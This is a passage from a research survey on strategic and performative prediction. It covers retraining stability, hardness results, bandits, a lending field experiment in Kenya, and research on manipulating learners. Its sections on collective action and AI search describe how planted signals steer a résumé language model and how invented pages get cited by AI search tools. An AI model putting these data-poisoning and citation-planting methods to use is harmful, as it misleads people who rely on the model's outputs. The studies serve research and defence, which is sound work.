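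The error there is still 10%. The perfect cutoff of 0.70 is also stable, but it appears to have an error of 20% in the data collected at 0.60, so the lender could keep retraining without finding it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly curved and the sources respond only weakly to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that the two can otherwise be far apart. They also give conditions under which the performative risk $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$ has no poor local minima, so a learner can search for the optimal model directly.

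The original paper also simulated retraining on the real credit records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants changed three of their ten features, including the number of open credit lines, in response to the model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and never settled when they responded strongly. Because a formula generated the responses, the simulation gives little evidence of how strongly actual borrowers respond.

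#### Using old data, or waiting for more

A learner can sometimes restore convergence by keeping its old data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a wider range of problems than training on the latest round alone. In the table's last row, pooling the two most recent rounds in equal parts makes the model settle near 0.45, because the overshoots partly cancel. Pooling doesn't help at $L=1.2$, where the model always drifts in the same direction.

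The learner also has to decide how often to release a new model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares releasing a model after every update with collecting more data before each release. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, waiting works better when the sources respond strongly to the model, and frequent releases work better when they respond weakly.

### Why stable models can be hard to find

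Retraining may fail where another method would succeed. With $L=1.2$, for example, solving $\theta=1+1.2\,\theta$ directly gives −5. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard in general, even when $\rho$ is only just above 1.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast general way to find it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

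The result holds even for squared error and a response as simple as $1+L\theta$, if the model has many parameters and each must stay within limits. Each parameter may then end up at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, and each affects the data that determines the others. With 100 parameters there are $3^{100}$ combinations, and no known fast algorithm always finds the right one. For a tolerance of 0.001, as Anagnostides and colleagues measure it, hard cases already exist at a $\rho$ of about 1.07. In a narrow range of $\rho$ closer to 1, retraining can fail but another algorithm is fast.

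They also proved a limit that does not depend on unproven assumptions about computation. A method that learns only by proposing a model and observing what model retraining would produce from it can need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. These results all concern the worst case, and ordinary problems with $\rho$ above 1 may well be easy.

A learner can force $\rho$ below 1 by adding a penalty on large parameters, which increases $\alpha$. With $L=1.2$, a penalty that raises $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.5 lowers $\rho$ to 0.8, and retraining settles at 3.33. The data produced by that model has a mean of 5, so the penalty stabilizes retraining but leaves a permanent error.

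Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues showed that finding the best rule for strategic classification is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues considered a more modest goal: a rule that the learner cannot improve by changing its decision on any single set of features. Finding such a rule is PLS-hard. PLS is the class of problems of finding a solution that no small change improves. Making one improvement after another always leads to such a solution, but it can take exponentially many steps.

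Their proof starts from the task of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that moving any one node would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. They turn the network into a population of applicants, in which accepting one more point corresponds to moving a node. The proof shows that a *stable* rule is hard to find, but it covers only a version of strategic classification in which the learner also influences the cost of changes, for instance through audits. Whether the same is true of ordinary strategic classification remains open.

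### What is gained and lost by leaving motives out

A distribution map can describe people who misjudge the rule, ignore it or imitate their neighbours. Models of individual motives usually assume that everyone responds perfectly, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report in their survey that the models' conclusions can depend heavily on this assumption. If even a small share of people don't respond, stable rules may no longer exist.

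In the cutoff example, retraining cycles if one applicant in ten never changes her score. The lender's data then always includes some honest, qualified people just below the cutoff, so retraining raises the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.59, lowers it back to 0.50 to accept these people, and starts again. The survey also notes that, across a broad class of assumptions about how people respond, the optimal rules that assume perfect responses impose the greatest social burden.

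The drawback is that data collected under one model reveals little about any other. A lender who knows applicants' aims and limits can work out the right cutoff from honest records alone, but one who knows only that applicants' data depends somehow on the cutoff has to try cutoffs on real applicants. Models with many parameters require far more of these trials. If the learner assumes a formula for the response and only has to fit its constants, four times as much data halves the error due to limited data. If it assumes only that similar models produce similar data, halving that error for a model with ten parameters takes roughly two thousand times as much. However, the formula may be wrong, and more data doesn't correct that.

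The map also doesn't distinguish gaming from improvement or show whether a change in the data left anyone better off. In its basic form, it always gives the same data for the same model, so it can't represent a source that remembers past rounds and plans for later ones.

### Sources who sacrifice now to gain later

Suppose a shop offers a customer one item a day for $6, and each item is worth $10 to her. She knows that the shop's software will cut the price to $3 for good if she refuses once. Refusing costs her the $4 she would have gained today but saves her $3 on every later day. If each day counts 90% as much to her as the day before, those savings are worth $27 to her now, so she refuses. The software then estimates that the item is worth less than $6 to her.

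Now suppose the software takes 20 days to react. The savings start so late that they are worth only $3.65 today, and she buys.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this into a general method. Let each round count $\gamma$ times as much to the source as the one before, and let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the learner ignores what the source does for $D$ rounds, all the source could gain from misleading it is worth at most

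$$\gamma^D+\gamma^{D+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

She will therefore never give up more than this amount in the current round. Her behaviour is a near-best response, and the learner can treat it almost as if she ignored the future. To reduce this amount to 0.01, the learner needs a delay of 66 rounds if $\gamma=0.9$, and 917 rounds if $\gamma=0.99$.

The method needs a second part because a learner can make serious errors if it treats near-best responses as exact ones. The customer may still refuse a price slightly below what the item is worth to her. An algorithm that then discarded every higher price would never recover the difference, so the learner has to leave a margin around each answer. In other games, a small sacrifice by the source can do more harm. An attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets may attack the slightly worse one to mislead the defender, and the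 defender's loss can be large.

The simplest way to create the delay is to run $D$ copies of a learning algorithm in turn, so that each sees the result of its last choice only after the others have moved. This multiplies the regret by up to $D$. Working in batches is often better. For setting prices over $T$ rounds, Haghtalab and colleagues obtained a Stackelberg regret, measured against the best fixed price, of order

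$$\sqrt T+\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

leaving out logarithms. The customer's patience then adds a fixed amount to the loss, which matters less the longer the shop stays in business. For strategic classification with $d$ features, their bound is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, so patience still multiplies the loss there, but only mildly.

Most of these results require the learner to know $\gamma$, and all of them require the source to believe that the learner will wait. The delay works on the customer because she also wants today's item. It would be useless against an adversary, who gives up nothing of value by misleading the learner.

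#### When the source leads

A far-sighted source can reverse the roles and treat the learner as the follower. Many learning algorithms guarantee low external regret, so they come to respond well to whatever the other side keeps doing. A source that knows such a learner's payoffs can commit to a pattern of behaviour and earn nearly as much as a Stackelberg leader would. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that a source cannot generally do this if it doesn't know the payoffs, even when it has narrowed them down to two possibilities. It can in some cases if it knows how the learner updates.

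People who let software act for them can also lie to that software. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two competing firms. With the numbers scaled up, each unit costs a firm $50 to make, and the market price is $100 minus the total number of units. Each firm tells a learning program its cost, and the program chooses how much to produce. If both tell the truth, each earns $278. If only one lies, claiming a cost of $37.50, its program produces more, the rival's program learns to produce less, and the lying firm's profit rises to $313. When both firms choose their claims to maximize their own profit, each claims $40 and earns only $200, even though both programs respond correctly to the costs they were given.

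### Options that inflate their own rewards

A website that recommends one restaurant to each visitor has to learn which restaurant is best while it makes recommendations. Learning theorists call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine, and call the options arms. In each round the learner picks one of $K$ arms and sees a reward, such as a rating. A popular method, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the arm more.

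In *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019) let each arm alter its own rewards, just as a restaurant can offer discounts to earn better ratings. Each arm tries to get the learner to pick it as often as possible, with a limited budget for the total change to its rewards.

Suppose the best restaurant deserves an average of 4 stars and a rival deserves 3.5. The rival can afford discounts that add 50 stars in total. Spread over 100 visits, they add half a star to its average, which is enough to draw level. After that the extra stars are spread ever more thinly, the rival's average drops below 4, and the website moves on. Each of the 100 visits cost half a star in quality, so the website has lost 50 stars, the same as the rival's budget. (This ignores chance variation in the ratings.)

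The general bound has the same form. Let $B$ be the combined budget of all arms except the best one. Over $T$ rounds, UCB and two other standard methods have a regret of order at most

$$\max\{B,\ K\ln T\}.$$

Feng and colleagues proved that this bound is tight. Under UCB, an arm does best by using its whole budget the first time it is picked, whatever the other arms do, and the loss can then reach the bound.

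An adversary with access to every arm can do much more harm. It can lower the best restaurant's ratings whenever the website tries that restaurant. The website soon tries it only occasionally, so the adversary rarely has to act again.

| Who alters the rewards | Total change | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | Order $K\ln T$ |
| Inferior arms, each its own | $B$ | Order $\max\{B,K\ln T\}$ |
| An adversary, any arm | Order $\ln T$ | Order $T$ |

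In a million rounds, $\ln T$ is about 14. A total change of that order has a negligible effect if it comes from self-interested arms, but an adversary can use it to make the learner choose badly almost all the time. Among bandit methods designed to withstand adversarial corruption, the best guarantee that Feng and colleagues cite grows with $KB$. With ten restaurants and a large budget, this guarantee is ten times weaker than ordinary UCB's guarantee against restaurants that promote themselves. It is not known whether those methods would actually do worse here.

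Feng and colleagues' bound depends on the assumption that nobody can lower the best arm's rewards. Under that assumption, it holds even if a single adversary controls all the other arms. But a restaurant that only wants customers has a reason to act like the adversary in the last row, and it has the means if it can post false complaints about its competitors.

### Groups that coordinate their data

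One freelancer among 30,000 can't change what a job platform's model learns about résumés. A hundred who agree on a plan may be able to. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied such groups, which they call collectives. If the members supply a share $s$ of the data, the learner trains on the mixture

$$P=s\,P^*+(1-s)\,P_0,$$

where $P_0$ is the ordinary data and $P^*$ is what the members submit.

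In the simplest plan, the members want the model to link a signal to a label of their choice. Each member adds the signal, such as a rare character, to her résumé and attaches the chosen label, such as "software developer". The plan succeeds to the extent that the trained model gives this label to any résumé with the signal.

Let $\xi$ be the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Let $\Delta$ be the largest lead that any other label has over the desired one among such data, between 0 and 1. If the learner finds the best classifier for the mixture, the plan succeeds with probability at least

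$$1-\xi\,\Delta\,\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

In the proof, the classifier picks the desired label for any résumé with the signal unless the ordinary data outweighs the members' data, which happens only where the members' data is less than $\Delta(1-s)/s$ times as common as the ordinary data. Such résumés make up at most $\xi\Delta(1-s)/s$ of the members' data.

Suppose one résumé in a thousand already contains the character, and take the worst case of $\Delta=1$. A group with 1% of the data then succeeds at least 90% of the time. If the character appears in only one résumé in ten thousand, 0.1% of the data is enough for the same success rate. A small group can succeed because its members compete only with the few other people who use the same character.

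#### The résumé experiments

Hardt and colleagues tested this on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with up to ten computing skills. The signal was an unusual dash after every twentieth word. When the group could change both text and labels, it could consistently control the model with fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the training data.

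Real freelancers may be unable to choose their labels, so in a second plan, only people who already had the desired label added the dash. About a tenth of them had to take part, which came to between 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on the skill. The model then included the skill among its predictions, but did not reliably rank it first. The plan worked much better when the researchers replaced some labels at random, which weakened the other clues in the text. It worked less well on models with less training. The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered.

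In all these runs, the researchers edited the résumés themselves, and the platform did nothing to stop them. A platform that removed unusual characters before training would eliminate this signal, though perhaps not one hidden in the choice of words.

The plan is technically a backdoor attack, but its aim is different because the members do not want to spoil the model's other predictions. The platform would get little warning from overall accuracy. By the measure used for malicious noise, an adversary with 0.5% of the data can force an error of only about 0.5% on ordinary cases, but the same share is enough to decide nearly every case that carries the signal.

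#### Other goals

A group can also try to make a model ignore a feature. For example, video makers who want a ranking to ignore length can each submit their video with the label that would be most likely if its length were unknown. This takes more people. If knowing the length shifts the probabilities of the labels by one percentage point on average, the bound of Hardt and colleagues requires a sixth of all video makers to participate for a 90% success rate.

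If the model is a single average, the members can shift it by exaggerating their reports, as the people did with their thermostat requests. To move an average from 50 to 52 on a scale that ends at 100, 4% of the sources have to report 100.

*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adds the goal of breaking an existing link between a signal and a label. It also addresses the practical problem that members don't know $\xi$ or $\Delta$. By pooling their data, they can compute a guarantee before they act.

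#### Imperfect and competing groups

*Sync or Sink* (2025) repeats the résumé test with members who make mistakes, either inserting the wrong character or putting the right one in the wrong place. Using the wrong character is worse, and the bound suggests why. Someone who does this adds nothing to the signal, so if half of a 1% group uses the wrong character, the guaranteed success rate in the example above falls from 90% to 80%. A misplaced character still adds to the signal, as long as few people outside the group use it.

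A firm may also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model and adds random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collectives that face such a firm. Differential privacy should also weaken small groups, since a group's influence is the sum of its members' influence.

Several groups may try to influence one model at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) sets up the résumé test with two groups that each plant a signal, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) provides a theory for any number of groups. The outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their goals agree. If two groups use the same rare signal for different labels, the best classifier assigns it the larger group's label, and the smaller group achieves nothing. If they choose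 the same label, their sizes add together. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives guarantees for such cases, which held for classifiers trained on artificial data and on US census data.

#### Why anyone would join

Once the model has learned the signal, a freelancer who never took part in the training can add the dash to her résumé and benefit too. Hardt and colleagues use a standard economic model of this temptation to free-ride. Suppose full success is worth $100 to each person, joining costs $10, and outsiders get 80% of the benefit. Before the $10 cost, a member then gets at most $20 more than an outsider, and proportionally less if the plan works only some of the time. It is therefore worth joining only if the group already succeeds more than half the time, and until it does, somebody has to pay the first members.

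## Whether real sources behave as the models assume

Most of the experiments described so far, including those on Brazilian reviews and altered images, simulated sources who know the rule and their own costs and respond optimally. Some researchers have modelled people who know only part of the rule, but according to Podimata, none of these models has become standard. A field experiment in Kenya tested the assumptions on people who had money at stake.

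### The Kenya experiment

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones. Borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits and adopt them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitated these lenders. Financial regulations kept them from making loans, so they paid participants who got the app to classify them in a particular way, for example as high earners.

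The 1,557 participants, all adults with smartphones, could keep the app for about 16 weeks. It recorded over a thousand features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not what anyone said or wrote. A survey supplied each person's income and other characteristics. The app first recorded normal behaviour in weeks without rewards. A dozen features of that behaviour explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so even honest data predicted income poorly.

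To measure manipulation costs, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour at a time. One challenge offered 3 shillings for each text sent that week, up to 250 shillings. The researchers also told participants the easiest ways to change each behaviour, which they had collected from focus groups, because real borrowers would discover these in time. Each extra US cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

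A simple model turns these responses into costs. Suppose a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of a behaviour, and a shift of $\Delta$ costs person $i$

$$\frac{\alpha\,\Delta^2}{2\gamma_i},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how hard the behaviour is to change and $\gamma_i$ how good she is at changing it. Her reward $\beta\Delta$ minus this cost is largest at

$$\Delta_i=\frac{\gamma_i\,\beta}{\alpha}.$$

The researchers set $\beta$ and observed the shifts, so they could estimate the rest of the model. They estimate that the same reward per action shifts outgoing texts about 17 times as far as outgoing calls, and that a person at the 90th percentile of skill can shift her behaviour 2.5 times as far as a person at the 10th.

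These differences in skill make the predictions less accurate. If everyone were equally skilled, every score would rise by the same amount, and the learner could subtract it. An insurer could do the same if all its customers wanted the same discount.

For the ordinary rule, the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. They limited it to three features so that participants could understand it. The income rule paid 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and 0.07 cents for each incoming text, and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The manipulation-proof rule minimises the error that remains after people respond as the model predicts. It paid nearly as much for calls but deducted only 0.11 cents for each outgoing text, because texts are easy to manipulate. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, deducting 0.12 cents for each.

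Participants then received one of the two rules at random. Some saw the weights and could try out different behaviour in a calculator, while others knew only what kind of person the app was meant to identify. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the weekly payment in dollars, for the targets of income, intelligence and phone activity combined.

| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-proof rule |
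|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Rule hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Rule shown, as the model predicted | 4.34 | 3.85 |
| Rule shown, actual | 4.93 | 4.31 |

When participants could see the rule, the manipulation-proof version had 13% lower error than the ordinary one. Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing a hidden ordinary rule with a visible manipulation-proof one raised error by only 8%, which Björkegren and colleagues treat as an upper limit on how much transparency increases the learner's error.

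About a third of the advantage was present even when the rule was hidden, possibly because smaller weights predict better in general. The model was better at ranking the rules than at predicting their errors. For income alone, it predicted an error of $4.66 for the visible ordinary rule, but the actual error was $3.87. For the three targets together, the actual error was higher than predicted. All these errors are large compared with the average payment of about $3.

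Participants' own responses to the income rules were not clearly different from zero. Those who saw a rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in weeks without rewards, as the rule encouraged. Those who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, both of which would have lowered their scores. The standard errors were 9 to 10 calls and 15 to 16 texts. The challenges about a single behaviour produced much clearer responses, perhaps because they told people exactly what to do and paid more for it.

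A learner that can't run such an experiment could ask experts. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given reward. The manipulation costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs but were too low. A lender who relied on these predictions would know roughly which features to trust, but would guard against more manipulation than actually occurs.

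### Evidence at the cutoff

Exact best responses would be visible in data. In the loan example, where applicants can raise their scores by 0.2, nobody reports a score within 0.2 below the cutoff, and a fifth of all applicants report exactly the cutoff. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved that such a gap appears whenever people respond exactly and some of them change their data.

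Several real datasets show no jump at the cutoff. Lenders in the United States commonly used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff for their best rates, but scores from 2003 show no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant just below a rounding point could gain a lot from a few fake reviews, but ratings show no significant jump at those points either.

Scores on New York's high school exit exams piled up just above important cutoffs until reforms in 2012, because teachers who graded the exams deliberately raised scores that fell slightly short. Dee and colleagues reported in 2019 that the pile-up disappeared once the reforms had largely removed teachers' opportunity to do this. The standard model assumes that everyone knows the cutoff and controls the exact score. This was true of the teachers, but pupils couldn't choose their exact score, though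 they also had good reason to want to pass.

Data can be smooth even when people respond to incentives, because they may respond imprecisely or, with credit scores, because different lenders may use different cutoffs. Incentives can distort official data greatly without any pile-up. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to report 16% fewer of them in a follow-up survey, to seem less wealthy. They also cite Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for social programmes, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

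Small changes to the standard model don't make it fit the smooth data. Differences in people's costs affect who moves but not where they stop. If people only approximate their best response, they may go past the cutoff but will never stop just short of it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that people in Kenya both went past the cutoff and stopped just short of it.

### The noisy-response model

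Jagadeesan and colleagues call predictions based on exact best response brittle, because a small departure from it can change them completely. For example, the lender's retraining cycles forever because one applicant in ten never changes her score. They propose modelling each person as responding exactly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. She acts as if the true parameters $\theta$ were $\theta+\xi$, where $\xi$ is a random error with mean zero. They add the error to the rule rather than to her behaviour because random behaviour could lead her to spend more on a change than acceptance is worth.

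The effect is easy to calculate for three equal groups of loan applicants. One group knows the cutoff, one thinks it is 0.1 higher than it is, and one thinks it is 0.1 lower. As before, every applicant can raise her score by up to 0.2 and is qualified if her true score is at least 0.5.

| Belief about the cutoff $t$ | Lowest true score that gets in |
|---|---|
| Correct | $t-0.2$ |
| 0.1 too high | $t-0.1$ |
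| 0.1 too low | $t$ |

Some people overestimate the cutoff and give up when they could have reached it, while others underestimate it and do too little to pass. A cutoff of 0.7, which would make no errors if everyone responded exactly, now misclassifies 10% of applicants. The best cutoff is 0.6, which misclassifies 6.7% and lowers the social burden on qualified applicants from 0.20 to 0.05. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' own version, people's errors in estimating the cutoff are normally distributed, so the data has no gap or pile-up, and a stable rule exists even if some people never respond.

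Besides the usual costs, the model requires only the size of people's errors about the rule. A lender could estimate this by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is, without trying any rule on real applicants. But the guarantee for this method is weak. With one feature, if the lender overestimates the standard deviation of these errors by 10%, the bound allows up to 46 percentage points of additional error.

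The lender can also ignore most of the population, because nobody spends more on a change than acceptance is worth. Only people close enough to a plausible cutoff matter. In the setting that Jagadeesan and colleagues analyse, the number of observations needed is proportional to the square of that group's share. If a fifth of applicants are close enough, the lender needs one twenty-fifth as many observations as it would if all of them were.

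### Mistakes that people share

Random errors that average zero partly cancel out across a population, but shared misunderstandings don't. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model people who misjudge how much weight a classifier gives to each feature, and therefore put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their user studies support the hypothesis that people's responses are biased in this way.

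Suppose a college's score gives an exam a weight of 0.8 and an interview a weight of 0.2, and an applicant needs four more points. If effort rises with the square of each improvement, she can gain them with the least effort by improving by 4.7 points on the exam and 1.2 on the interview. An applicant who mixes up the two weights improves by 1.2 points on the exam and 4.7 on the interview, which raises her score by only 1.9 points. The college then rejects her, which helps it if she is unqualified and harms it if she is qualified. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that biased responses like hers can leave the learner better or worse off than fully rational ones would.

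*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) uses prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which losses weigh more than equal gains and people misjudge probabilities. It tests the model on responses from later experiments by Ebrahimi's group, one on job applications and one on medical treatment. On both datasets, the model predicted the changes people made more closely than the rational model did and led to more accurate classification. A model with more adjustable parameters has an advantage in this comparison, so predicting how people respond to a new rule would be a stronger test.

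Applicants can also ask a chatbot what to do. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) examines whether the standard model still approximates applicants' behaviour if they follow the chatbot's advice. It uses responses from language models, so it shows what advice people would get but not how many would take it.

### Publishers who write for AI search

An AI search tool searches the web, selects some pages and writes an answer that cites them. Publishers who want to appear in those answers are in much the same position as loan applicants, except that they can write whatever they like and the rule for selecting pages is secret. Marketing firms sell help with appearing in the answers under the name generative engine optimisation. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies 13 providers that advertise such services. One English-language firm's prices start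 at $29 a month and another's at $2,500 a month.

Liu and colleagues showed that a publisher can learn enough about the rule by observing its results. They put 120 questions to ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek, and collected 17,211 citations. Each tool's 20 most-cited websites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations, and many of these sites let anyone post. The researchers tried to open accounts and publish on 22 such platforms, and found only low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them.

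They then wrote articles about an invented concept, an opinion on an existing debate and an invented product. Each article contained made-up phrases or numbers that would identify it if a tool repeated them. They published articles on each topic on nine platforms and questioned all ten tools daily for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited it within a week | Later answers that cited it | Later answers that repeated a marker |
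|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages cover only tools that had cited the topic, starting from the day each first did so. Over all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker. DeepSeek cited nothing on any topic. Qwen, a Chinese tool, cited the opinion and the product but never the invented concept. When the experiment was repeated with ten other invented topics, it succeeded at least once for nine of them, and nothing from the tenth appeared in any tool's answers.

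The choice of platform mattered greatly. In each of five comparisons of similar articles, the one on a frequently cited platform appeared first. On a rarely cited platform, it took at least 20 posts to produce any sign of success, and 40 posts on a self-hosted site received no citations within a week. On one popular platform, citations rose from 24 for one post to 128 for twenty, but each number of posts used a different topic, which may explain part of the difference.

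The researchers played the source in these tests. To see what a real source does, they paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research method. Within 28 minutes, the firm had published 13 posts on five platforms. Within another hour, Doubao, a Chinese tool, cited one of them and repeated its markers. The firm's choices were close to the best response, with 11 of the 13 posts on platforms that the tools often cited. Four of them were on Toutiao, which requires authors to have a following before they can post, but the firm used established accounts, so its costs were very different from a newcomer's. One purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

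Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, ran a similar test but described the source as a spreader of disinformation. They invented 56 topics, published one page on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Of the 504 answers, 31% cited the page, used its content or listed it as a source. The rate was 56% for pages on a long-established website, 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google, and zero, across 135 answers, for pages on new sites they had not submitted.

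Asking a sceptical question made little difference to whether the planted page appeared, but it made warnings more likely. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a page, 27% warned about it or expressed doubt. Guerra and colleagues also tested features that marketers recommend, such as statistics and a summary near the top, and detected no effect. Only ten of the 56 pages lacked these features, so a modest effect is still possible. If the features have no effect, publishers who work on their wording misjudge the rule, which Ebrahimi's model allows.

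### Telling a marketer from a propagandist

Liu and colleagues had marketing in mind and Guerra and colleagues had disinformation in mind, but they made similar pages. Both teams had a language model draft articles about things that did not exist, and added statistics and references to make the articles more convincing.

A self-interested source produces the data that best serves its utility under the learner's current rule. A marketer and a propagandist both want the tool to cite their page, and both want to keep their costs down. If their best responses to the current rule are the same, they produce the same data, and the learner can't tell them apart however much of it it collects. The learner can infer a motive only from situations in which the two would act differently.

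The tool could make the two sources behave differently by changing its rule. Suppose that placing a page costs $14 and a citation with a link is worth $50 to either source. Without the link, a citation is still worth $50 to the propagandist but only $5 to the marketer, who needs the link to her shop. Both publish while answers include links. If the tool stops linking to new pages, the marketer stops publishing and the propagandist continues. But the tool would have to remove links to honest pages too, and a patient propagandist could stop publishing for a while to pass as a marketer.

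Liu and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text for accounts that suddenly change topic, near-identical posts on several platforms and posts published within minutes of each other. The marketing firm's accounts, for example, had previously posted about unrelated businesses. These signs point to a coordinated campaign, but an honest company announcing a product might produce some of them too. Liu and colleagues stress that the signs do not prove intent and that their false-alarm rate is unknown.

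A defence may not need to identify a source's motive. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes one in which a language model sorts search results by the reliability of their source. The model may use reliable results as evidence and suspicious ones only as a fallback, and it must ignore those marked for removal. This treats a marketer and a propagandist alike, which is reasonable if the goal is only to keep unreliable claims out of the tool's answers. The fallback could still let a planted page through when no other page covers the topic, as in the tests with invented concepts. According to Guerra and colleagues, earlier research on Kremlin-linked websites in chatbots' answers also traced the problem to a shortage of other sources rather than a flood of propaganda.

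A source's motive matters more for predicting what it will do next. Higher costs should drive away a marketer once they exceed her expected profit, but may not stop a government propagandist with a large budget. The marketer will probably target questions about what to buy, while the propagandist will probably target questions about politics or war. Under a worst-case analysis, the tool would guard every topic equally.

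### Missing evidence

The Kenya experiment compared a rule designed for self-interested people with an ordinary one, but not with one designed for an adversary, so it can't show whether knowing what people want works better than assuming an adversary. Testing all three on the same population would. The test should also include an ordinary rule with equally small weights, to separate the benefit of anticipating manipulation from that of shrinking the weights.

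Such a test would have to last longer than the weekly challenges did, because people may learn to manipulate better over time. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on Chilean fish vendors, who can become better at evading a ban on selling an endangered fish when enforcement increases. Real loans would also be a stronger incentive than a few dollars a week. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) still called for evaluation "on real humans and in the wild" five years after the Kenya experiment.

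Researchers also need records of people's true features before and after a rule takes effect, to distinguish gaming from improvement and to measure how many people never respond.

For AI search, the most useful evidence would be a large collection of pages whose authors' motives are known from payment records or confirmed propaganda campaigns, along with ordinary pages on the same topics. Researchers could use it to measure how often a detector mistakes an honest publisher for a paid one, and whether marketers and propagandists respond differently when a tool changes its rule.
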